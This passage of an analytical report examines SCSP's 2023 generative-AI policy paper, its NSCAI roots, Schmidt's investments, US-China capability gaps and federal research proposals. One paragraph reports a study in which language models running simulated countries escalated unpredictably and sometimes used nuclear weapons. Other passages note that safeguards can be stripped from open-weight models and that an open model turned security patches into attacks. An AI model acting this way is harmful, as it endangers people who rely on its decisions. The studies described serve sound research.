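# SCSP's 2023 Report "Generative AI: The Future of Innovation Power"

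## Who wrote the report, how and for whom

*Generative AI: The Future of Innovation Power* is a policy report that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank just outside Washington, published on 12 September 2023. In it, SCSP urged the US government to treat leadership in generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, as a national security priority in its rivalry with China. The report has two parts, a general assessment and six memos to the President and Congress. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, founded and chairs SCSP and has financed it through a family foundation.

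### From a federal commission to a private project

The people behind SCSP had already done similar work for the government. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the President. Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete against China in the AI era. They wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

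NSCAI clearly influenced the 2023 report. Its commissioners agreed on seven principles in their interim report of November 2019, and the first was that global leadership in AI is a national security priority. The first of SCSP's two principles in 2023 is nearly the same sentence with "generative" added. SCSP's central conclusion therefore predates ChatGPT by about three years, though generative AI added urgency and some new evidence.

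NSCAI dissolved on 1 October 2021, and Schmidt announced its successor four days later. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) listed a bipartisan board that again included Work, along with the former defence official Michèle Flournoy, the former deputy national security adviser Nadia Schadlow, and Mac Thornberry, who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, NSCAI's executive director, became chief executive, and much of the commission's staff joined him. But SCSP had a new legal footing, describing itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund (SCSP, 2021).

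The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued NSCAI for its records, and in June 2020 a federal court ruled that the commission must hold open meetings and make its papers public. The law behind that ruling covers federal advisory committees but not private foundations like SCSP, so it gave outsiders no right to attend SCSP's meetings or see its papers.

SCSP modeled itself on the Special Studies Project, which ran from 1956 to 1960. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, another family foundation, paid for the project, and Nelson Rockefeller recruited Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, to direct it. Its panels covered subjects from military strategy to economic policy. The military panel rushed out its findings soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and called for a large arms build-up. President Eisenhower took up many of the panel's main recommendations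 in his January 1958 State of the Union address. In the preface to the 2023 report, Schmidt and Bajraktari write that each major technological leap has brought a call for the President to adopt a national strategy, and that SCSP embraces "that same model".

The Rockefeller project was an attractive model because a privately funded group with well-connected members had changed national policy within months. SCSP also copied its layout, with six standing panels whose subjects match the six memos. But the Soviet missile lead that alarmed Americans in those years turned out not to exist, so the project is a better example of how to get a government's attention than of how to assess a rival's strength.

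### A task force, a staff and three chatbots

Two groups with different roles shaped the report. The first, SCSP's Generative AI Task Force, met three times in spring 2023 to draw up options for government, industry, universities and allies. Andrew Moore, who had sat on NSCAI while at Google, co-chaired it with Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. SCSP's staff thank both men in the acknowledgements for bringing in "some of the major frontier model companies and researchers", but don't name the companies.

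The staff then wrote the text. They describe the Task Force's recommendations as "incorporated into this report" in one place and say elsewhere only that many of its findings "informed" the report. In the opening assessment, they credit the Task Force for only one passage, the definition of generative AI. So readers cannot tell which proposals came from the outside experts, and they have no grounds for treating the six memos as positions that the AI companies endorsed.

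The staff disclosed on an opening page that they also used ChatGPT, Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) and Anthropic's Claude. The tools helped them find and summarise research, brainstorm text, try out writing styles, look for supporting examples, and test the report's claims for gaps and counterarguments. They said humans closely reviewed any text, source or number that a chatbot generated, which leaves open how much of the published wording began as chatbot output.

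Some of the footnotes cite people connected to SCSP. For the claim that AI is changing how scientists work, the staff cite an article by Schmidt. On China's military plans, they cite a paper that Work, an SCSP board member, wrote with Greg Grant, who is on the report's staff list.

SCSP released the report in stages. It published the executive summary first (*Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Executive Summary of Fall Report*, 2023), then the memos one by one, and the complete text a week later (*Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Fall Report*, 2023). The report's intended readers already knew SCSP. *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023), an official witness biography, had introduced Schmidt to Congress that March, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken sent video remarks to SCSP's technology summit on 21 September.

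### The technology as it stood in September 2023

ChatGPT had been public for just under ten months at the time. The staff wrote that historians would see 2023 as the start of the AI era, and Washington was moving faster than usual. In July, OpenAI, Google and others had promised the White House to watermark AI-made content. On 10 August, the Department of Defense had set up Task Force Lima to study military uses. Many officials were still learning the vocabulary, and the report's argument relies mostly on four terms.

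Generative AI learns patterns from data and produces new text, images, audio or code from a prompt. The best-known kind, the large language model, trains by predicting the next word in a sequence. The staff explain that the model develops an internal representation of meaning as a by-product, which is why it can do much more than complete sentences. They also explain that its best-known fault, giving fluent answers that can be false, arises because it has no built-in store of facts to check against.

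A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The staff's examples included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, which newer models have long since overtaken. The term had only just entered policy discussions, so AFP's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) explained it to readers in July, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

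*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. The staff wrote that the performance of the main type of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), had risen about a thousandfold since the deep-learning era began, and that training a leading model took thousands of GPUs. They treated access to compute as the main limit on building more powerful systems. Compute comes up often in the policy chapters because governments can subsidise it or deny it to a rival.

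An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The report uses the older label "open-source" and gives Meta's Llama 2 and the Emirati model Falcon as examples. The staff saw benefits in such models, especially for universities, which commercial competition was shutting out of the field. They also thought it technically possible to strip the safety guardrails from nearly any of them. They concluded that the spread of these models "is irreversible", and that the government should build resilience instead of seeking controls it could not obtain.

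### How the document fits together

Part I, the assessment, covers the technology, its limits and its dangers, and then compares the United States with China. The staff sort the dangers into competition between great powers, misuse by people, and misalignment. They define misalignment as a gap between what a user intends and what the model produces, and give bias, factual error and missed context as examples. That is narrower than the usual meaning in AI safety research, where the central worry is a capable system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Part I also discusses more powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence, but mostly as a future development for which the nation should prepare.

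Part II holds the six memos.

| Memo | SCSP's main contention |
|---|---|
| Innovation | The first nation to master AI-driven invention gains "innovation power", and with it military, economic and cultural strength |
| Governance | Rules are falling behind the technology, and America should offer a democratic model that others want to copy |
| Economy | Gains in productivity depend on compute, data and people |
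| Foreign policy | The State Department should promote American and allied technology platforms and lead talks on the gravest risks |
| Defence | The Pentagon should experiment widely and develop models trained on military material |
| Intelligence | Spy agencies should adopt AI at once to keep their advantage over China |

The executive summary ties the report's parts together in a numbered scheme of two principles and three "moves". The principles are that leadership in generative AI should be a national security priority, and that winning the competition between technology platforms is critical to American prosperity. The moves are to "set the conditions" (data, compute, talent and investment), "shape the terrain" (rules at home and abroad) and "accelerate implementation" (use inside government).

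The report sets out two objectives between its principles and its moves, and these are harder to reconcile. The United States and its allies should lead AI innovation and set the rules. They should also avoid a destabilising AI arms race, through dialogue, shared norms and enforceable consequences for breaking rules on AI weapons. The staff do not rank the two. In one sentence of Part I they write both that the United States seeks to avoid an arms race with China and that its military is moving too slowly to keep pace. In the summary of the defence memo they want to strengthen American "military overmatch". The combination is defensible, since a country that leads has more say over the rules, but it works only if Beijing treats American superiority as a basis for talks rather than a reason to speed up. Critics of the whole approach disagree with SCSP on this point.

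### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt has advised the government on AI while holding stakes in the industry, and critics have objected to this in both of his roles.

The complaints about Schmidt began with NSCAI. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had helped write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. Schmidt replied through a spokesperson that he had followed all the rules and procedures during his time on the commission, and CNBC found no indication that he had broken ethics rules. According to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment in 2019 while he was publicly warning about Beijing's "autocratic agenda". The group counts the investment among his ties to Chinese AI. The two criticisms attribute conflicting interests to him, a financial stake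 in American efforts to outdo China and friendly dealings with the rival he was warning about.

Criticism of SCSP itself has been more about how it was set up. EPIC called it a "privatized version of the AI Commission" and noted that the same three men, Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari, had founded it with Schmidt's money. EPIC also objected on policy grounds, because it thought the government had put its resources into rolling out untested AI systems when it should have been building oversight and the capacity to enforce civil rights law.

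Other accounts concern Schmidt's broader influence. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites another outlet's finding that his venture funds and others in which he has a stake had made at least 57 AI investments. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that he and his associates did much to shape the 2022 law subsidising American chip-making, and that his investments could benefit from it.

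Eric Schmidt is open about being an investor, and his website lists his venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, alongside SCSP. When he launched the project, he said that federal grants had helped pay for his graduate studies. He added that he had been glad to start "giving back" through work for the Pentagon, which explains his motives but does not remove the conflict of interest.

Public spending on compute and faster government adoption would enlarge the market for the kind of company the chair's funds back. Investment totals cannot show that money shaped any particular recommendation, and the report's arguments should be judged on their merits. But the opening pages include a five-point disclosure about chatbots and no comparable statement about the chair's holdings, which a reader in Congress would probably have found more useful.

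### SCSP since the report

SCSP now brings industry and government together as well as publishing reports. According to Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*, Schmidt was still its chair in June 2025, when he appeared at its AI+ Expo in Washington. In *The Countdown is On*, SCSP's president, Bajraktari (2026), invited developers, policymakers and "curious" citizens to the next expo. George Washington University (2026) expected that event, in May, to draw more than 20,000 people, with Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Department of Defense among the exhibitors. SCSP (2026) announced Google's return as a sponsor, so companies now help pay for at least part of its work.

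SCSP has also widened its range of subjects, with commissions on robotics, quantum technology and fusion energy. In December 2026 it published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force on work, which it ran jointly with NVIDIA, the AI chip designer. The task force found that AI had not caused mass unemployment, called early labour market signals mixed, and made 19 recommendations, including subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses. The task force's title included NVIDIA's name alongside SCSP's, whereas SCSP had not named the companies that helped to inform its 2023 report.

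## Why the report sees a contest with China, and who disagrees

SCSP treats generative AI as a contest between nations because it sees national power as depending more and more on how well a country invents and adopts technology. It argues that generative AI speeds up invention, and that the inventions in turn improve the AI. The first country to master it would therefore gain a lead that others would struggle to close, and SCSP considers China the rival best placed to take that lead from the United States. Most of the dispute is about whether being first would give a country such a lasting lead.

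### Innovation power

The staff define innovation power as a nation's capacity to invent, adopt and adapt to new technologies. Schmidt had set out the idea a few months earlier in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Innovation Power* (2023). The essay opens with Ukraine in February 2022, when Russia had more than twice as many soldiers and over ten times the military budget, and US intelligence expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two. Ukraine turned to technology, for instance by moving critical government data to the cloud, out of reach of Russian missiles. Schmidt argues that innovation power adds to both hard and soft power. In November 2023 he told a Harvard audience that it would eventually replace soft power, according to Cunningham (2023), in *Eric Schmidt on Benefits, Challenges of AI*.

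The definition of innovation power covers both inventing technology and adopting it, and the staff often write as if a country that can do one can also do the other. Ukraine is a good example of adopting technology, but it did not invent cloud computing. One of the staff's main critics thinks a country can have one ability without the other.

The report gives historical reasons for urgency. It says the United States once led in 5G networks and hypersonic weapons and lost its advantage because it did not try hard enough to keep it. In the 1990s, many Western commentators expected the Chinese Communist Party to struggle to control the internet, but China built a censored version that flourished.

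The military evidence is weaker. The staff write that China's armed forces aim to "intelligentize", or build AI into their operations, by 2027. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) describes a looser goal, in which Beijing wanted to speed up its work on modern equipment, networks and AI together by 2027 and "basically complete" military modernisation by 2035. Stokes found little public information about AI systems in service, though Chinese secrecy makes that hard to interpret. He also thought China might fall short because it would have to pioneer new methods, whereas before it could copy them.

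### The flywheel

A flywheel is a heavy wheel that is hard to start and then keeps itself turning. SCSP's innovation flywheel has four stages:

1. AI merges with other technologies, such as biotechnology, energy and manufacturing. A chemist might use a model to search for new battery materials.
2. The results change how people work and show them what AI can do.
3. Companies and governments reorganise their priorities around it.
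4. The new money and attention improve the chips, algorithms, data and talent behind AI, and better models start the next turn.

The staff's best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within a year of its publication in July 2021, it had predicted structures for nearly every protein known to science. The staff add that this was possible only because biologists had already built large public datasets, which many other fields lack. AlphaFold is evidence for the first stage, but it is little evidence for the fourth, in which scientific gains are supposed to feed back into AI.

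The staff conclude from the flywheel that the nations that first use generative AI to out-innovate their rivals "are unlikely to be caught". This follows only if the leader innovates faster than its followers and keeps most of the gains to itself. Elsewhere in the report, the staff doubt the second condition, because they expect even frontier capabilities to spread over time through deliberate release or leaks. SCSP's announcement of the memo, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Innovation and Economy Memos from Fall Report* (2023), has the same tension. It refers to the first nation to "master" the change, then quotes David Lin, a senior director, contrasting generative AI with "technologies that can be singularly mastered".

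By late 2026, AI was clearly speeding up some research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

The flywheel also depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the leading labs give different accounts of whether it does. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building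 Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

These reports conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted finished tasks and DeepMind measured the pace of progress. A lab can automate half of its shorter tasks and still hardly speed up if the remaining work or the supply of chips holds it back. The fourth stage has probably begun, but it is unclear how much the gains compound. Even fast compounding would support SCSP's conclusion only if followers fell further behind as the leaders automated more of their research, which we can check.

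### The two countries in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 SCSP's staff judged Chinese models to be "at least a few months behind" American ones, based on what companies had shown publicly. Later estimates mostly compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Because the leading open models are now Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, that comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries.

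In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability and looked separately at hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post from after January 2025, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot access.

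| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall test scores, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity analysis | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
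| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

On the general measures, China was still a few months behind after three years. The real gap is probably larger than 93 days, since developers can tune their models to public tests and American labs have stronger models they have not released. A few months may also mean a bigger difference in capability than it did in 2023. Epoch AI says the average gap it measured is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Still, the United States has not pulled away in the way the flywheel argument predicts.

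Private funding turned out to be a poor guide to how close the contest was, because Chinese labs kept within months of the leaders while their share of that funding shrank. SCSP's staff reported that American AI start-ups raised $47 billion in private capital in 2022, against $13.5 billion for Chinese ones. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

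Two other Chinese handicaps mattered less than the staff expected. The staff noted that less than 2% of the web was in Chinese and nearly 60% in English, but also that Chinese firms were training models on English. They thought censorship would make Beijing wary of general-purpose models and push companies towards industrial uses. Chinese labs have since published general-purpose models that anyone abroad can retrain, whatever rules apply to chatbots inside China.

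The chip shortage has been a more serious constraint. The staff cited estimates that Nvidia had as much as 95% of China's market for AI chips in 2022. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A successful launch could overwhelm an American company too, so this is at most weak evidence that the chip shortage is holding Chinese companies back.

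US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it is hard to say how much of the shortage is due to them. SCSP's staff warned that Chinese firms were renting restricted chips through cloud providers, and wanted those providers to check who their customers were. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, was still discussing a "remote access loophole" in December 2026. The US government has also relaxed its policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The effect of strict, consistent controls is therefore untested.

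Americans also disagree with Chinese officials, and to some extent with each other, about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese development told Reuters it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

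If the official is right, Chinese labs can follow American ones closely but will find it hard to overtake them, and the gap should grow once American companies block distillation. If the gap stays the same after that, or a Chinese lab reaches a major new capability first, distillation cannot be the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Either way, distillation is a problem for the idea of an uncatchable lead, because a company that sells access to its best model also gives its rivals material to learn from.

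### Open-weight models

In 2023 open models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored Meta's Llama 2 at 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7, on a scale where 100 was the best result of the period. By December 2024 China's open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

SCSP's staff worried that open platforms would help Chinese firms catch up by building on other people's work. This did happen. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military use. But the staff did not foresee that American companies would also build on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In December 2026 Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the best closed models, nearly three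 months further back than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This is a setback by the report's own standard, because its second principle is that America must win the competition between technology platforms. Chip controls may even have contributed to it. Krywko explains that releasing a model's weights lets other organisations run the model on their own hardware, so Moonshot can reach users it lacks the computing power to serve.

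The staff were right that nobody can reverse the spread of models already released, since thousands of people have copied the files. Future releases are less certain, because companies must keep choosing to give away expensive work. The long-term path depends more on economics than on ability, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Governments could also restrict releases, although Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

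The dangers the staff described are now easier to demonstrate. Software makers often publish a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM 5.3, so the practical answer is to deliver updates faster, which is the sort of resilience the staff recommended in place of controls.

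### The danger of racing

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the best-known case against treating AI development as a race. It argues that merely talking about a race can create suspicion and make cooperation harder. An actual race also tempts developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict, and a victory could concentrate great power in very few hands.

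The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that large technology companies invoke China to portray domestic regulation as a threat to the national interest. This criticism is only partly fair to SCSP, whose staff warn against being "paralyzed by a desire to eliminate every risk" but also call for a federal privacy law and other rules for AI. It does make Schmidt's investments more important, since he would benefit from light regulation.

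The staff concede much of this. Avoiding an arms race is one of their two objectives, and they write that commercial pressure had already led American developers to release models without matching safeguards. They note that Beijing may worry about the United States at least as much as about AI. They even compare the present to the years before the First World War, which supports restraint more than the military superiority they want.

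SCSP replies that America should lead and negotiate at the same time. It believes talks go best from a position of strength, and points to the decades when Washington competed with Moscow while also talking to it. It wants American and Chinese leaders to discuss AI when they meet, and companies from both countries to join related discussions, so that each side can explain its intentions and avoid surprises.

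Some evidence supports this. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement required little of either side and included no way to check compliance. The Soviet precedent also fits the staff's argument poorly, because the first agreements to limit strategic arms came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States.

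The main disagreement is over how Beijing and the AI companies respond to pressure. In 2017, before Congress created NSCAI, China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the commission's warnings cannot have started China's effort, though they could have accelerated it. Evidence that Chinese spending and secrecy rose after American moves and levelled off during calmer periods would support the critics, as would internal records showing that labs shortened safety tests because a rival was about to release a model. If Beijing kept to its own timetable regardless of American moves, SCSP's position would look much stronger.

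### Is it enough to be first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions what the two countries are competing for. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares two explanations of how industrial revolutions change the balance of power. The familiar explanation is that a country dominates a new industry early and profits from its head start. Ding argues instead that the balance depends on how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, a process that takes decades.

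He thinks history supports the second. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine-based production through many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry in the 1980s but did not overtake America, which made wider use of computers. The successful countries trained many ordinary engineers, who mattered more than a few brilliant inventors. For AI, this argument would shift attention from the best model to the millions of people and firms that could use a good one.

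SCSP's staff accept part of Ding's argument. They cite his earlier work when discussing user training, and a few lines before the claim about being uncatchable, they write that technology leadership depends on willingness to "adapt, and adopt". They also warned that China's government might be able to push AI into many industries faster. Their best answer to Ding is that a technology that can do research on its own, which electricity and computers could not, might reward an early leader far more quickly. Ding's theory also rests on a few cases, all from before such a technology existed.

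So far the American economy looks more like Ding's account. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. But slow early growth is expected under either theory if the flywheel has only just begun to turn. A better test would compare countries over the next decade. Ding is right if countries that adopt AI widely, using models built elsewhere, gain as much as the countries that build the best ones. If the builders' productivity grows faster even when everyone has access to good models, being first matters in the way SCSP thinks it does.

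### Schmidt's later views

Schmidt has since changed his emphasis. In 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task. The three argue that if one country tried to gain control of such AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to make it stable. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect it would provoke these countermeasures.

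This is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the first nations to get ahead are unlikely to be caught. Schmidt still supports competition, and he and his two co-authors want America to make more of its own AI chips and keep advanced ones from adversaries. But their plan works only if governments can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence and can reach the machines involved, and an advance in algorithms might leave little for a spy or a satellite to detect. The best evidence on this is probably classified.

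Schmidt also moved closer to Ding's view in August 2025. In a New York Times essay, he and the technology researcher Selina Xu worried that Silicon Valley was too fixated on building superhuman AI. They thought the United States could fall behind China, which was concentrating on putting existing AI to use.

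## What the report asked the government to build and fund

By late 2026 the US government was using AI in its own agencies, especially in the armed forces, much as SCSP had wanted. It had done far less about the new institutions, research budgets and visas that SCSP also asked for. The report's influence on any of this is hard to judge, because many of its proposals came from NSCAI or existing agency plans, and many officials had similar ideas after ChatGPT came out. A later policy that resembles one of SCSP's proposals is therefore weak evidence of influence, unless an official document credits SCSP or borrows something distinctive, such as a name.

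The innovation memo uses the flywheel argument to justify eight "national moves".

| Move | What SCSP wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A White House technology council and two supporting bodies | The bills for the council and one of the bodies lapsed |
| Briefings | Regular sessions with AI experts for senior officials | The Senate held nine forums of its own in 2023 |
| National laboratories | More partnerships with companies | Partnerships grew, especially from 2025 |
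| Moonshots | Large projects with clear goals | The Energy Department began a similar science platform |
| Basic research | Full funding of the CHIPS and Science Act | Congress cut the National Science Foundation's budget in 2024 |
| Total research | Federal R&D at 1% of GDP by 2026 | About 0.6% |
| Grants | A fast, AI-assisted grant programme | The foundation announced a different flexible scheme, Tech Labs, in 2025 |
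| Steady money | An annual technology fund | One-off sums in the 2025 budget law |

### A technology office in the White House

SCSP thought that nobody in government was responsible for overall technology strategy. It wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to set that strategy and carry it out. An Office of Global Competition Analysis would compare the United States with its rivals and keep working when presidents changed. Companies could advise both bodies through the US Advanced Technology Forum, a federally chartered non-profit.

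Members of Congress introduced bills for the council and the analysis office in 2022, and senators proposed the office again in 2023 in the Global Technology Leadership Act. All these bills predate the report and lapsed when their Congresses ended. SCSP lists no bill for the forum. NSCAI had recommended the council in 2021, so any influence on the bills probably came from that commission.

The main objection to the council is that the White House already has staffs for national security, economics and science, and another one without control over budgets might only add meetings. SCSP partly accepts this, saying the three bodies would work only if they had enough authority, money and expertise. In 2025 President Trump gave much of the coordinating work to his science office and to David Sacks, an investor he appointed as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. This gave AI an advocate in the White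 House but did not provide the permanent analysts SCSP wanted.

### The research budget

SCSP estimated that raising federal R&D spending to 1% of GDP would take about $83 billion more over two years. Defense One's *US must harness generative AI in competition against China, think tank warns* (2023) gave the starting point as 0.66%, or roughly $183 billion of a 2023 GDP of about $27.7 trillion. The full increase would have brought spending to $266 billion. But by 2026 GDP had grown to roughly $32 trillion, partly through inflation, so $266 billion would have been only 0.83% of GDP, and reaching 1% would have taken $320 billion.

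SCSP probably started from a higher figure, President Biden's 2024 request of about $210 billion, which it wanted Congress to grant first. Adding $83 billion gives $293 billion, or 1% of a $29.3 trillion economy, a plausible forecast for 2026 at the time. Even from this higher starting figure, the full increase would have fallen short of 1%, at about 0.92%.

Actual federal R&D spending stayed near $200 billion, or a little over 0.6% of GDP. The total depends on how much late-stage weapons development is counted, but another $30 billion would raise the share only to about 0.7%. SCSP had also asked Congress to fill a gap of about $5 billion in the science part of the CHIPS and Science Act, but Congress cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, from about $9.9 billion in 2023 to $9.1 billion in 2024. President Trump then proposed much deeper cuts for 2026,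 most of which Congress rejected.

The request for $14.2 billion more for non-defence AI research seems to come from NSCAI's plan to double that spending every year. The plan implied spending $16 billion in 2025, compared with the government's existing spending of about $1.8 billion. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed NSCAI's eventual goal of $32 billion a year and credited the commission by name. The endorsement documents NSCAI's influence rather than that of SCSP's report, and Congress never provided anything close to the money.

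SCSP says in a footnote that each extra dollar of federal R&D would raise total US R&D by $8, because private investment would follow. It took the figure from a 2022 study by the consultancy Fathom. At that rate, the $83 billion increase would have added $664 billion to US R&D, which totaled about $890 billion in 2022. SCSP also reports that companies funded 70% of US R&D in 2018 and the federal government funded 22%, or about $3.20 of private money for each federal dollar. For the $8 figure to hold, each new federal dollar would have to attract $7 of private money, more than twice as much.

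Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found a smaller effect across rich countries, where a 10% rise in government-funded R&D led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded R&D. With the 2018 shares, $1 of federal money would raise the total by a little less than $3. Fathom's study looks ahead to 2035, so its $8 may include effects that take many years, but SCSP gave no period. The $8 figure is too uncertain to use in a budget, though federal research may well be worth the money even if each dollar adds only $3, or $1, to the total, since much of its value goes to people who never paid for it.

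### Three moonshots

The science platform has come closest to being built. SCSP wanted to combine scattered federal projects into one AI system for scientific discovery and suggested housing it at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have the supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to begin the Genesis Mission, which connects the supercomputers and data of all 17 laboratories to AI models that can help plan and run experiments. A month later, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA, had signed agreements to take part. Congress had already given the department $150 million in July to prepare laboratory data for AI and start building models. That money partly addresses the shortage of datasets outside biology that SCSP had identified.

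The two designs are alike, but the Energy Department did not need SCSP to suggest the idea. SCSP cites a 2023 department report on using AI for science and security, which was based on the laboratories' own workshops.

AlphaStrategy was more ambitious and less convincing. SCSP named it after AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. It would combine predictive models of economics, diplomacy and war with live public information to give national leaders one more source of advice. As evidence that this could work, SCSP cited a commercial model that had predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost to the day. SCSP's source was an article co-written by the head of the company that made the model. One correct prediction means little without a count of the false alarms, and US officials had also publicly warned of the invasion. Go also differs from a real crisis,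 because it has fixed rules and a program can practise by playing itself millions of times.

SCSP's own defence staff were more careful. In SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they called the models of the time "descriptive and not predictive" and doubted that they could produce original recommendations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result doesn't prove that such a system must fail, but it is a reason to test one for years before a president relies on it. The nearest later project is Thunderforge, for which the Pentagon hired Scale AI in March 2025. It has the much narrower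 job of helping military commands with planning and war games.

MedShield would be a biodefence centre in the Defense Department, open around the clock like NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. It would watch for new diseases worldwide and quickly develop, test and manufacture vaccines and drugs. Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced a MedShield bill in 2024, but it did not pass in that Congress. Its name suggests that it was probably linked to SCSP's work. In August 2025 the health department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA is among the fastest ways to make a new vaccine.

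### Compute, data and talent

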